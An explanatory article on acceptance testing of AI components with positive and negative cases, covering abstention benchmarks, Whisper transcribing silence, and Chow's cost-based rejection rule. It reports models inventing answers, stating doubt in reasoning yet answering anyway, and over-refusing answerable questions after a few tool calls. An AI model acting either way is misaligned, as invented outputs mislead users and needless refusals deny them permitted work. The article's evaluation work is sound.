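# Positive and negative case testing for AI systems: checking correct outputs and checking when output should be withheld

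## What positive and negative cases are

Testers use positive and negative case testing to decide whether an AI component is fit for use. They give the component positive cases, which are inputs that should produce a correct output, and negative cases, which are inputs that should produce no output, and record what it does with each.

A component that reads the total from supplier invoices should return 1,240.00 when given a clean scan with "Total due 1,240.00" at the foot. It might also receive a photo of another invoice with the bottom third cropped off. The photo shows a few line items, but not the total or the discount and tax that a clerk would need to work it out. The component should then return "no result", so that a person can ask the supplier for a complete copy.

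The clean scan is a positive case, a test input for which the system should produce an output, with a standard for judging whether that output is correct. The cropped photograph is a negative case, a test input for which the system should withhold output. The tester has to write down the expected result for both cases before the run. Myers (2012) explains in *The Art of Software Testing* that without a written expected result, people tend to accept a plausible wrong result as right.

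A buyer or operator uses an acceptance test to decide whether a component may go into use. The *Standard Glossary of Terms used in Software Testing* from ISTQB (an international board that certifies software testers) ties the term to acceptance criteria, the conditions that a component or system must satisfy before a user or customer accepts it. Similarly, the *Evaluate* chapter of the Australian Government's technical standard for AI says that formal testing starts when the team freezes a version of the system, and that the results determine whether that version goes into production.

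"Component" means the part under test, usually a learned model plus the ordinary code around it. That code can suppress the model's output, so changing a threshold or a prompt makes a different component. The term "component testing" can mislead, because testers use it for the checks that developers run on one part in isolation. A component can pass all of those checks and still fail its acceptance test.

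### What counts as withholding

Withholding means giving no substantive output. It looks different from one kind of component to another.

| Component | An input that calls for no output | What withholding looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier that sorts documents into invoices, credit notes and reminders | A photograph of a car park | An empty result, a "none of these" label, or a handover to a person |
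| Language model answering questions about a contract | A question about a clause that the contract lacks | "I don't know", a refusal, or a request for the missing document |
| Agent with tools (a language model that acts through other software) | An order to pay a supplier that has two bank accounts on file | No payment, and a question about which account to use |
| Automatic emergency braking in a car | A bridge over a clear road | No braking |

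Withholding is hardest to identify in language models, because a written response can withhold an answer partly rather than completely. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention (the field's usual term for withholding), treats it as a spectrum. It counts plain refusals, cautious answers with a disclaimer, and responses that set out several views without choosing one. It classes ignoring the question or answering a different one as a failure to follow instructions, not as abstention. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to judge other models' responses. The judge's instructions also count expressions of high uncertainty as abstention, but not answers that take the question as written without enough caveats.

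Many acceptance tests need a stricter definition of abstention than much of this research uses. Much of the research would count "The total may be 1,240.00, though the image is incomplete" as a form of abstention, but if the next program extracts the number and pays that amount, the caveat has no effect. The safer rule is to count any usable answer as output, however hedged it is. Where a person reads every response, a buyer might reasonably choose a different rule, but should do so before anyone sees the results.

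### The word "negative"

A negative case checks whether an AI system withholds output when it should. This differs from a negative result in medicine, which means that the test found no disease, and from the "negative class" in machine learning, which is often the class of healthy patients, legitimate emails or honest transactions.

For a program that looks for tumours in scans, a healthy patient's scan is a positive case, because "no disease" is an output and, for this patient, the correct one. A scan blurred beyond reading by the patient's movement is a negative case, because the program should withhold its output. Returning "no disease" for the blurred scan would be dangerous, since the doctor couldn't tell it from a real all-clear.

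The distinction is less clear for a component whose only output is an action. An emergency braking system can only brake or not brake, with no separate way to report "nothing ahead". An empty road is therefore a negative case, because the system should take no action.

*Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* (2024), a study of multiple-choice questions with an "I don't know" option, uses "negative class" for the unanswerable questions. This matches the usage in acceptance testing but is the reverse of what a radiologist would expect.

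### Four outcomes

A test can have four outcomes, depending on the type of case and how the system behaves: correct output, wrong output, withheld output, and output that should have been withheld.

| | System produces output | System withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Positive case | Correct output, or wrong output | Withheld, but output was due: over-withholding |
| Negative case | Wrongful output | Withheld, as it should be |

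Over-withholding means withholding output on a positive case, such as returning "no result" for the clean scan. Wrongful output is any output on a negative case. A total returned for the cropped photograph is wrongful even if it later turns out to match the original, because the component had no basis for it and its next guess will probably be wrong.

Combining wrong output and wrongful output into one error count hides which problem a system has. *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* combines them in its basic tally, which counts both a wrong choice on an answerable question and any choice on an unanswerable one as false positives. Suppose two invoice readers each process 100 legible invoices and 100 cropped ones. Reader A misreads 20 of the legible invoices and withholds output on every cropped one. Reader B reads every legible invoice correctly but invents totals for 20 of the cropped ones.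 Each has 20 false positives, but A needs to read more accurately, while B needs to withhold output more often on cropped invoices. The study also reports accuracy separately for answerable and unanswerable questions, which would show this difference. A would score 80% on legible invoices and 100% on cropped ones, while B would score 100% and 80%.

A component that returns "no result" for everything passes every negative case, so testing whether it withholds output correctly also requires positive cases. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore pairs two rates: how often the model abstains on queries that require abstention, which should be high, and how often it abstains on answerable queries, which should be low.

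Researchers disagree about whether a case's type in the table depends only on the input or also on the system. Wen and colleagues hold that a model should abstain when the question has no answer, and also when the model would probably answer incorrectly. On that view, if a particular component can't read a legible invoice, it should withhold output for that invoice. One formula in their survey accordingly counts wrong answers to answerable questions as cases where the model should have abstained.

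The tester has to decide whether each case is positive or negative before the run, from the input and the agreed purpose. If the type depended on what the component could read correctly, a weak component would face fewer positive cases than a good one. Developers are right to make a component return nothing when it is about to misread an invoice, but withholding on a legible invoice still counts as over-withholding for every candidate. The buyer can treat that as a less serious failure than a wrong total.

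One run may not show which outcome a case belongs to, because some AI systems give different outputs for the same input. A component can withhold an answer on one run and give one on the next. In *Statement 26* of its standard, the Australian Government suggests running a case several times and setting a threshold for passing.

### Why a learned component answers by default

Conventional software often withholds output without being specially designed to. For example, a hand-written rule that looks for the word "Total" and the number beside it returns nothing when both are cropped out of a photograph. Learned components tend to return an answer even when the input doesn't contain one.

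A standard classifier computes a score $z_i$ for each class it knows, and then converts the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The division makes the probabilities of the known classes add up to 1, whatever the input. If the document sorter scores the photograph of the car park at 3 for invoice, 0 for credit note and 0 for reminder, softmax turns those scores into about 91%, 4.5% and 4.5%. Scores of −7, −10 and −10 would give the same percentages, since only the differences between scores affect the result. So even if a picture that resembles none of the classes scores low on all of them, the percentages won't show it. The 91% means only that "invoice" is the best guess if the picture must be one of the three documents.

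Developers can add a class for everything else, or set a minimum probability below which the component returns nothing. But a minimum of 90% would not filter out the car park.

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it uses softmax again to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it picks one. There is always a likely next token. After the words "Total due:" it is a number, even though the photograph is cropped, unless training has taught the model to account for the missing line. The model outputs "I don't know" only when training or instructions have made that more likely than an answer. An agent built on such a model has the same tendency, but its likely continuation may be a payment order.

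Developers often succeed in training models to withhold output, and Wen and colleagues review a number of these efforts. Fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples) with cases where abstaining is right makes models abstain more readily, and so does telling the model to answer only if the question is answerable. But several teams in the survey found that this kind of fine-tuning also made models refuse questions they should have answered. Researchers disagree on whether a model that learns to abstain in one field will also abstain when it should in another. A tester therefore can't assume that a component that withholds correctly on one type of input will do so on another.

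### Operating conditions

Operating conditions are the stated range of inputs and circumstances in which the system is meant to work. For the invoice reader, they might be scans and photographs of invoices in English or German, from suppliers in the European Union, with one currency per invoice. Transport engineers call this range the operational design domain (ODD). For a vehicle function, it includes road types, speeds, weather and light.

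An input from outside the operating conditions, such as an invoice in Polish, is often a negative case. But the cropped photograph could be in German, from a regular supplier and in euros, which would put it within every range on the list, and the system should still give no output for it. A tester who looks for negative cases only outside the operating conditions will miss those within them, which turn up every week.

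Time can be one of the operating conditions. Wen and colleagues describe a set of questions about 2023 elections that the models in the study could not answer reliably because their training data was older. A newer model might answer them all. A buyer can therefore state in the operating conditions which period the component has to know about.

In acceptance testing, coverage is the share of the stated operating conditions that the test cases reach. Much of the literature on abstention uses "coverage" to mean the share of inputs on which a system produces output, but "answer rate" is a clearer name for that.

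### Where the practice comes from

Software testers used both kinds of case long before anyone applied them to learned models. Myers tells testers to try invalid and unexpected inputs as well as valid ones, and to check that a program doesn't do anything it shouldn't. His example is a payroll program that prints every paycheck correctly but also prints extra ones for employees who don't exist. ISTQB's *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024), the basis of its entry-level certificate, states that acceptance criteria should describe both positive and negative scenarios and that the team normally writes the positive tests first.

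Testers use the term "negative test" in different ways. OpenSSF's *Negative Testing* (2025), a glossary entry from a foundation for open-source security, equates it with testing on invalid input, such as letters in a field for numbers. Ministry of Testing's *Negative Testing*, from a professional community of testers, treats the things a system must not do as part of its normal function rather than as rare exceptions. The second meaning fits AI components better. The cropped photograph is a valid image file and would pass any check on format or size. It is a negative case because of its content, which is what the buyer wants the component to judge.

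Myers also wrote for people looking for bugs, who should assume that the program has errors and count a test as successful when it finds one. *Myers' testing principles* (2015), a set of University of Auckland lecture slides, raises an objection from acceptance testing, where nobody should submit a product for its final test without strong confidence that it will pass. The buyer of an AI component expects some errors and has to decide how many and which kinds to tolerate, so neither attitude quite fits.

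In November 2025, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* (TS 42119-2), a technical specification that applies an existing family of software testing standards, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, to AI systems. It requires testers to follow part 2 of that family for test processes and part 3 for documentation, and it draws on part 4 for test design techniques. The team chooses tests based on risk, by listing what could go wrong and weighing the likelihood and consequences of each problem.

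The ISO/IEC specification's additions for AI include two levels of testing. Software teams commonly work through unit, integration, system and acceptance testing. The specification inserts data quality testing and model testing between the unit and integration levels. Data quality testing examines the data behind the model, and model testing checks that the model performs acceptably in its intended context of use. Acceptance testing still comes last, so good results for the model alone don't replace it.

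The specification defines 46 terms, but "negative case" and "withholding" are not among them. It defines the expected output of a classification model as "one or more classes", which excludes returning no class. A team can still use the risk process to test withholding, by entering "returns a total for an illegible invoice" as a risk and choosing negative cases to test for it.

ISO/IEC's *Software and systems engineering — Software testing* (2020), an earlier report in the 29119 family, identifies the oracle problem as the main challenge of testing AI. Testers often find it hard to determine the correct result, and therefore whether a test has passed. For negative cases, the expected result is always no substantive output, which is usually easy to check. The hard part is deciding beforehand whether a case is negative, such as when a total is smudged but half-legible.

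## Why tests on normal cases alone are not enough

Every positive case calls for output, so a component that withholds output when it should and one that never withholds it can respond identically to all of them. Adding a thousand more positive cases won't distinguish the two. That requires negative cases, which a team may be tempted to skip because they take work to prepare.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) gives an example from function calling, in which a language model turns a request into a command for another program. Two small, now old open models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, got 54.5% and 55.5% of their calls right, which most buyers would treat as a tie. The test also included requests that none of the available functions could handle, where the model should make no call. Llama made no call on 79% of those requests, and Mistral on only 46%.

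The problem gets worse when a team uses the test results to improve the component. If a developer changes the prompt so that the component answers more readily, its score on positive cases tends to rise, because a withheld output earns nothing and a guess is sometimes right. The change also makes the component more likely to answer when it should withhold output, but the suite has no negative cases to detect this. If the team keeps every change that raises the score, it unintentionally pushes the component towards always answering.

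Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* warns that "one-sided evals create one-sided optimization." Its example is web search in Claude.ai. If a team tests only whether the model searches when it should, the model may end up searching for almost everything. Anthropic's team therefore wrote both queries that should trigger a search, such as a question about the weather, and queries that should not, such as "who founded Apple?", which the model can answer from what it already knows. The Apple question is a negative case even though the user gets a reply, because the test checks whether the model withholds the search. The team needed many rounds of changes to both the prompts and the tests to get the balance right. Anthropic reports this from experience and gives no figures.

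### AbstentionBench

*AbstentionBench* measures how often language models answer when they should not. Researchers at Meta shortlisted 82 existing datasets and built a collection of 20, with more than 35,000 questions. They grouped the questions that call for abstention into six scenarios:

- The answer is unknown to anyone.
- The question rests on a false premise.
- The answer may have changed since the model's training.
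- The answer depends on personal views.
- The context lacks a necessary detail, such as the dog's weight in a question about a dose per kilogram.
- The user's intention is unclear.

For three of the datasets, the researchers made unanswerable versions of standard maths and science questions by deleting all the context before the final question.

A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether each response was an abstention and agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample. Because roughly one label in eight is wrong, small differences between models mean little. The main measure is recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the tested model abstained.

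The study tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Model size made almost no difference to average recall, which was nearly the same for the versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. The type of question mattered far more, with recall nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions and close to zero on a set of medical questions with missing details.

Accuracy on answerable questions was also a poor guide to how well a model abstained. More accurate models tended to abstain better on maths problems with the context removed, but worse on questions whose answers had changed since training.

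The most discussed finding is that reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, abstained less often than the ordinary models they were built from. The researchers tested two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B. Abstention fell by an average of 24%, and it fell even in maths and science. When the researchers let s1.1 reason for longer, its accuracy rose, but its abstention stayed flat on one maths dataset and fell on another. The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but gave a definite final answer anyway. However, two pairs of models are weak evidence for a general claim, and varying the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

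The team also tracked abstention in one open model, Tülu 3, across its stages of training. Abstention mostly improved during training on example responses and human preferences, but got worse in the last stage, which rewards answers that a program can check as correct. The researchers suggest that this clear-cut reward biases a model towards definite answers. If so, this is the drift described above, caused by training instead of prompt changes.

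Describing when to abstain in the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the user's question) raised recall without causing much unnecessary abstention. The researchers doubt that this fixes the underlying weakness. For an acceptance test, the result matters more than the cause, so a buyer can test the component with the prompt in place.

### What has changed in the models of 2026

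AbstentionBench tested models from 2024 and early 2025. Results from newer tests aren't directly comparable because the questions differ, but they show that many current models do withhold output, sometimes far too often.

*EarthRecord* (2026) tests agents that answer questions about land change from satellite images. It includes 12 questions for which the evidence is insufficient, and each model attempted them three times. Ten models abstained in at least 30 of their 36 runs. The test also records abstention on "recognition" questions, which do have an answer.

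| Model | Abstained when evidence was insufficient (36 runs) | Abstained on recognition questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 35 | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 5.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32 | 32.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5 | 0.0% |

On recognition questions alone, Gemini 3 Flash would look like the most useful of the four models and the most willing to answer. The other column shows that it answers almost regardless of the evidence. Haiku 5.5 has the opposite fault of withholding answers too often, and it would score above Sonnet 5.5 on a test made only of negative cases.

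Three of OpenAI's models also often withheld answers they should have given on the recognition questions: GPT-6.1 Sol in 29.7% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 38.8% and GPT-6.1 Terra in 42.9%. They usually gave up after two or three tool calls, mostly without looking at an image. Terra declined 28 of these questions in all three attempts, but Opus 5.5 answered 15 of those 28 correctly every time.

A high abstention rate doesn't prove that a model can tell which questions it should decline. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions on Arctic science and then replaced the correct option with a wrong one. With the correct option present, abstention ranged from 0% to 63%. Removing it raised abstention by only about 5 percentage points on average, and the rise was statistically significant for just two models. The models differed mainly in how readily they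 abstained overall, which had little to do with whether a correct option was there.

That readiness also changes with the task. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra almost never abstained on the Arctic questions when the correct option was present, and abstained at most about 11% of the time when it was missing. *FinCutBench* (2026), which looks for the date a model's financial knowledge ends, gave the same two models questions from January to September 2026 with an "I don't know" option. Sol chose that option 87.4% of the time and Terra 63.7%. A buyer therefore can't predict how a model will behave on their own negative cases from its results on someone else's.

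FinCutBench also shows how counting correct answers can reward guessing. GPT-6 Astra chose "I don't know" on 96.4% of questions and got 98.4% of the rest right. Terra was right on only 52.2% of the questions it answered, but it answered more of them, so it scored 18.9% overall against Astra's 3.5%. Astra may well have been too cautious, because it got 53.8% right when it had to choose one of the four options. Still, a team choosing by overall score would pick Terra, even though almost half of its answers were wrong.

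### Reasoning and search

The effect of reasoning training also appeared in a wider comparison. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared reasoning models from six families with their instruction-trained counterparts. The instruction-trained models were better at abstaining than at answering. Reasoning training shifted the balance towards answering, and the reasoning models also produced long chains of reasoning on questions where they should have abstained.

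In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined that reasoning by giving five open reasoning models 1,000 maths problems, each with a defect such as a missing quantity or an unrealistic condition. They instructed the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information. In the main comparison, the weakest model did so 16.9% of the time and the best 54.2%. When the models failed, they either invented the missing detail and solved the problem with it, or repeated the same doubts until they reached the 10,000-token limit.

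The team then interrupted the failed attempts partway through and asked for an answer. In more than half of the cases where the model was going in circles, it could give a correct "I don't know" at one of these stops. The models could also often explain what was wrong with the problem, though this evidence is a little weak because asking why a problem is unanswerable reveals that it is. A second experiment avoided this difficulty by training a simple classifier on the models' internal activations to separate answerable from unanswerable problems. By the end of the reasoning, the classifier was usually right more than 80% of the time. The information was therefore present in the model but often didn't determine the output.

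If a model expresses doubt in its reasoning but still answers, it hasn't withheld the answer, just as adding a caveat to an invoice total doesn't withhold the total. When Liu and colleagues monitored the internal signal and prompted the model to abstain, however, the weakest model's abstention rate rose from 16.9% to 60.9%, while its accuracy on answerable problems fell by only about one percentage point.

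Search might help a model withhold answers, since finding nothing gives it a reason to stop. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested nine models with and without search on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. The answerable and unanswerable questions were similar in length and subject. For example, "What is the capital of Georgia?" counts as unanswerable because it could mean the country or the US state, and the matching answerable question specifies the country.

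Search raised average accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered average abstention on unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. The paper gives these changes in relative terms, as 24.0% and 12.8%. Much of the fall in abstention comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight lost about 2.5 points on average, and one of them improved slightly. Search therefore brings a large and consistent gain in accuracy, with only modest harm to abstention for most of these models.

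The likely cause is the material that search returns. People write mostly about what is known, so only 13% to 22% of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions indicated that there was no answer. Models abstained about 90% of the time when all the evidence indicated that there was no answer, but less than 20% of the time when all of it seemed to support some answer.

Xie and colleagues also found that GPT-4o-mini became less likely to abstain on an unanswerable question after a run of answerable ones. If users will hold long conversations with a component, a tester should put some negative cases late in a conversation, after several ordinary questions.

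*DeclineCraft* (2026) found that search can have the opposite effect. A single round of retrieval raised Gemini 3 Flash's rate of correct abstention on unanswerable questions from 3.7% to 71.3%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 45.0% to 87.7%. The results may differ because DeclineCraft's unanswerable questions concern pages published after a cut-off date, so a search can reveal that the information is missing. A search is less likely to reveal that a question is ambiguous. Reasoning again reduced abstention. When Gemini 2.5 Flash's "thinking" mode was on, its rate fell to 6.7% without retrieval and 73.7% with it.

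### Speech recognition on audio without speech

Speech recognition has an unusually clear negative case. If a recording contains only silence, music or traffic, the system should output no text.

The standard measure of quality, word error rate, doesn't cover this case. It counts the substituted, deleted and inserted words and divides by the number of words in the correct transcript:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

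Word error rate is undefined for an empty reference transcript, because $N$, the number of words in the reference, is zero. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) also notes that the metric assumes a transcript with words in it. A team that reports only word error rate has in effect tested only positive cases.

In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) ran OpenAI's widely used speech recognition model, Whisper large-v3, on 301,317 audio files without speech, and it produced text for 40.3% of them. Two phrases, "thank you" and "thanks for watching", made up about 35% of the invented transcripts, probably because Whisper was trained on video subtitles. Some of the rest were obscene or threatening.

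*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) found higher rates with different recordings and settings. The same model wrote words for 61.9% of 42 silent clips, 97.0% of 600 music clips and 89.9% of 1,168 clips of other sounds. If a lone full stop also counts as output, the rate is 100% for all three types of clip. Published rates for one model can therefore vary widely depending on what counts as output.

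Zolkepli also shows how this failure can escape notice when preparing clean test data removes most of the negative cases. A search for invented text found it in 0.41% of clips from GigaSpeech, a collection of podcast and YouTube audio that its makers had cut to the spoken parts. The rate was 54.70% in AudioSet, which also comes from YouTube but was not cut this way.

The study also measures what happens when developers focus only on withholding output. One version of Whisper, which a Malaysian group had tuned with a large amount of non-speech audio, wrote words for just 16.7% of the silent clips. But it recovered only 41.1% of short spoken phrases, against 69.8% for large-v3, and it deleted the speech entirely in 58% of clips with repeated words. Its training had made it write less whether or not anyone was speaking.

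Zolkepli then trained 33 pairs of models. The only difference within each pair was that one model was also trained on recordings of voices actually speaking the phrases that Whisper tends to invent. These extra positive examples reduced invented words in 31 of the 33 pairs and improved the recovery of real phrases in 32. This is the best direct evidence here for using both kinds of case, although it concerns training examples, not test cases.

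Newer recognisers do better but still sometimes produce text when there is no intelligible speech. *From Transcription to Reformulation* (2026) tested several on 520 clips of noise, silence, music and unintelligible speech. The smaller of two Qwen-ASR models produced text for 14.4% of them and the larger for 9.8%. General models that accept audio can fail in the same way. In an example from *HalluAudio* (2026), a user asked what the speaker said in a recording with no intelligible speech. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered, "She asked if I had seen the movie", and GPT-4o-Audio invented a sentence about tuition costs.

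### Negative tests in machine-learning projects

Some teams may believe that they already run negative tests, and one study suggests that the practice is well established. *An empirical study of testing machine learning in the wild* (Openja, Khomh and colleagues, 2024) examined 1,588 test cases from 11 popular open-source projects, including a self-driving platform, a speech recogniser and a drug-discovery library. On average, 24.52% of the tests were negative tests.

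The study defines a negative test as a check that software handles invalid input without crashing. One test gives the word "unknown" to a function that expects image data as numbers, and succeeds if the function raises an error. Others check for a missing file, a network timeout, or a request for a prediction before the model has been trained. In each case the refusal comes from ordinary code around the model, so these tests don't show what a trained model does with a well-formed photograph of the wrong thing.

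The category closest to withholding is "thresholding", which accounts for 0.48% of the tests. It includes tests of the minimum confidence a program needs to keep a detection. The study's sample code for this category feeds random numbers to the thresholding function and checks the arithmetic, without using a trained model.

The survey covers only 11 projects, most of them older than today's language models, and their teams may have evaluated the models outside the test code. It therefore can't show that developers fail to test whether a system withholds output when it should. But a supplier who says a quarter of its tests are negative may be counting tests of error handling, so a buyer should ask to see some of the test inputs.

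### Objections to negative cases

Testers can sample negative cases from the inputs they expect, as they already do with positive cases. The supply of both is endless, and no team could test everything that might reach an invoice reader, from a blank page to a wedding photograph. Even a small sample can expose a large difference, as when EarthRecord separated Gemini 3 Flash from Opus 5.5 with only 12 questions. Anthropic advises teams to start with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, though that advice is for early development and not for a final acceptance decision.

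The objection does limit what a buyer can conclude, since success on one kind of negative case may not carry over to another. For example, Tülu 3's training improved abstention in most scenarios but made it worse on questions with missing context.

Others point out that negative cases are rare in use, so errors on them sometimes hardly affect the overall result. If those errors are also minor, a handful of test cases is enough. But rare errors can be serious and can fall mostly on certain people. In a study of Whisper cited by Zolkepli, Koenecke and colleagues (2024) found wholly invented phrases or sentences in about 1% of transcripts. Of those, 38% contained something harmful, such as violence or a false claim of authority. Whisper invented text more often for speakers who pause for longer, a symptom of the language disorder aphasia, and an average over all users would hide this difference.

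Rarity is also a reason to collect negative cases deliberately. If one input in a hundred is negative, a random sample of 200 will contain about two, which is too few to reveal anything but a near-total failure. The tester can gather more negative cases and then allow for their true frequency when estimating the overall harm from errors.

The most practical objection is that a filter placed before the model can catch bad inputs, so the model doesn't need to. This works well in speech recognition. Barański and colleagues put Silero, a voice detector, in front of Whisper and tested the pair on recordings that mixed speech with other sounds. The share of transcripts with detected invented text fell from 21.3% to 0.2%, and word error rate from 104.8% to 8.0%. A different voice detector reduced the share only to 12.5%, so the choice of filter matters a great deal. The researchers don't consider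 any of the methods they tried complete protection.

Filtering the output instead can still miss invented text. Barański and colleagues removed repeated text and a list of phrases that Whisper often invents, and then detected no inventions. That result was guaranteed, because they used the same list and repetition check to detect inventions. When Zolkepli compared large-v3's output on speech-free clips with a much longer list of 40,891 phrases, only 53.6% of the output matched exactly.

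Filters can also block good inputs. *Solving versus Verifying* (2026) describes a system for tax questions in which a second model call checks the case for contradictions and can overrule the answer. The system abstained in 70% to 83% of the cases that required it, but its accuracy on cases without a contradiction fell by up to 5.1 percentage points. The tester should therefore leave the filter on and run both negative and positive cases through the whole component to find what the filter misses and what it wrongly blocks.

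## Specifying when the system must withhold output

Before calling a case negative, a tester needs a written requirement that the system withhold output in that case. Without one, a supplier whose component guessed a total can reply that the buyer never prohibited guessing.

When the invoice reader returns a total, a payment program pays it without anyone checking. If the invoice reader returns "no result", a clerk handles the invoice by hand, which costs 1 unit. A wrong total costs 10 units, because someone has to notice the mistake, correct the payment and settle the matter with the supplier. The buyer's first draft requires the invoice reader to return "no result" when nobody could reliably read a total from the image.

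That sentence is too vague to test. The buyer can make it precise by considering the component's purpose, what a valid input contains, the operating conditions and the consequences of each kind of mistake.

The intended use determines what counts as a total. The program pays whatever amount it receives, so "total" has to mean the amount now due. The intended use also excludes some documents. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) suggests that authorities ask the developers of an AI system "What should the system not be used for?" For the invoice reader, the answer includes quotations, credit notes and payment reminders. They all show a legible total, but the program shouldn't pay any of them as a new invoice.

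The input specification describes a valid input, such as one complete invoice per file with every page present. The cropped photograph breaks this rule, and so does a file that contains two invoices, even though both totals are legible. The operating conditions add the limits on language, supplier location and currency.

These three sources still leave open how sure the component has to be before it returns a total. That depends on the costs.

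### Chow's rule

In 1970, C. K. Chow published a rule for deciding when a classifier should withhold its output. Suppose the component's best candidate for the total has probability $p$ of being correct. Let $C_e$ be the cost of an error and $C_w$ the cost of withholding, and let a correct output cost nothing. Returning the total then has an expected cost of

$$(1-p)\,C_e$$

while withholding always costs $C_w$. The component should therefore return the total only if

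$$(1-p)\,C_e < C_w, \quad\text{or}\quad 1-p < \frac{C_w}{C_e}$$

The system should return output only when the probability of error is below the cost of withholding divided by the cost of an error. For the invoice reader, that ratio is 1/10, so the component should return a total only if it is more than 90% likely to be correct. Returning the total costs an average of 0.5 units at 95% and 2 units at 80%, compared with 1 unit for the clerk.

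Researchers usually set the penalty for an error to 1 and call the penalty for withholding $c$. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states that the system should withhold output if the most likely answer has a probability of $1-c$ or less, and otherwise give that answer. This rule remains the standard definition of optimal withholding in recent work such as *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025).

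The 90% threshold applies to each invoice separately, so a high average accuracy doesn't satisfy it. Suppose a component is 99% likely to be right on each of 900 invoices and 80% likely on each of another 100. If it returns a total for every invoice, it will make about 29 errors, for an accuracy of 97.1% and a cost of 290 units. If it withholds the totals for the 100 difficult invoices, it will make about 9 errors, and the cost will fall to 190 units, including 100 for the clerks.

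Chow's rule can't determine which test cases are negative, because a case has the same type for every candidate component, but the rule depends on each component's own chance of being right. The buyer can instead apply the same 90% threshold to a careful clerk who sees only the image. If the clerk couldn't expect to be right more than 90% of the time, nobody can read the total reliably, and the case is negative.

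### When the confidence or the costs are wrong

The rule assumes that the component's confidence is calibrated, so totals reported with 95% confidence are correct 95% of the time. If only 80% of them are correct, the component will return totals that cost 2 units each on average, when withholding them would cost 1. If the component is too cautious and reports 85% confidence for totals that are correct 97% of the time, it will send clerks invoices that would cost only 0.3 units each on average to process automatically.

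*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that nobody knows these probabilities exactly in practice. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues, who showed that Chow's rule performs poorly when the estimates are far off and proposed a separate threshold for each class. If the invoice reader's confidence was accurate for scans but too high for photographs, a buyer could similarly set a separate threshold for each.

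The confidence doesn't have to be accurate everywhere, because the decision to withhold depends only on whether it is above or below the threshold. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the penalty for withholding is 0.2, which sets the threshold at 80%, so it doesn't matter whether the true probability is above 88% or above 96%. Developers should check calibration most carefully near the threshold.

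They can also choose the threshold from results on labelled examples. If totals are correct more than 90% of the time only when the component reports at least 98% confidence, they can set the threshold at 98%. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* describes a method of this kind that picks the thresholds with the lowest total cost for a two-class classifier. The method is equivalent to Chow's rule in theory, but the studies cited in the paper found that it worked better on real data.

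The rule also assumes that the buyer knows the costs, but buyers often have only a rough idea of them. If a wrong total costs between 5 and 20 times as much as manual handling, the threshold lies between 80% and 95%. The buyer could test at both ends of that range and see whether the decision changes.

Costs can also vary from one invoice to another, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* allows for this by making $c$ depend on the input. An error that costs 100 units would call for 99% confidence. The cost of withholding should include the clerks' own mistakes. If typing in a total costs 1 unit and clerks get 2% of totals wrong, withholding really costs 1.2 units and the threshold drops to 88%. (The 1 unit in the invoice example already includes such mistakes.)

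Manual handling also becomes more expensive when too many invoices arrive at once. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* describes Pietraszek's "bounded-abstention" model, which deals with this by minimising cost while keeping the share of withheld inputs below a fixed limit. A buyer with two clerks may need such a limit.

### Four reasons for withholding

Even a well-chosen confidence threshold works only for inputs similar to those the developers used to set it, and some outputs are unacceptable at any confidence score. A requirement should therefore separate four reasons for withholding output.

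The system must withhold output when the input is outside its operating conditions. If those conditions exclude Polish, the component might still read a Polish invoice correctly and report 99% confidence, but the buyer has no evidence that the confidence score is reliable for Polish. The usual mechanism is a check before the model, such as a language detector.

Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, tested how much such limits matter. They flew a drone, standing in for an air taxi, with a model that looks for people on the landing pad. The drone was allowed to fly at up to 100 metres and 15 metres per second, but the model's limits were 20 to 50 metres, at most 10 metres per second and a camera tilt of no more than 10 degrees. Across all flights, 74% of the model's detections were correct and it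 found 51% of the people (played by puppets). On images within the limits, those figures rose to 96% and 87%. The improvement comes from leaving out the harder images, so a pilot still has to check the landing pad when the drone is outside the limits.

**Information is missing.** The cropped photograph is within the operating conditions, so a language detector will let it through. A confidence threshold may let it through too. If the visible items add up to 1,000.00, the model may add 19% tax and return 1,190.00 with high confidence, even though the missing part shows a discount. The component needs to check that the image contains everything the answer depends on. A separate step could look for the foot of the invoice, or the model could be trained on incomplete examples.

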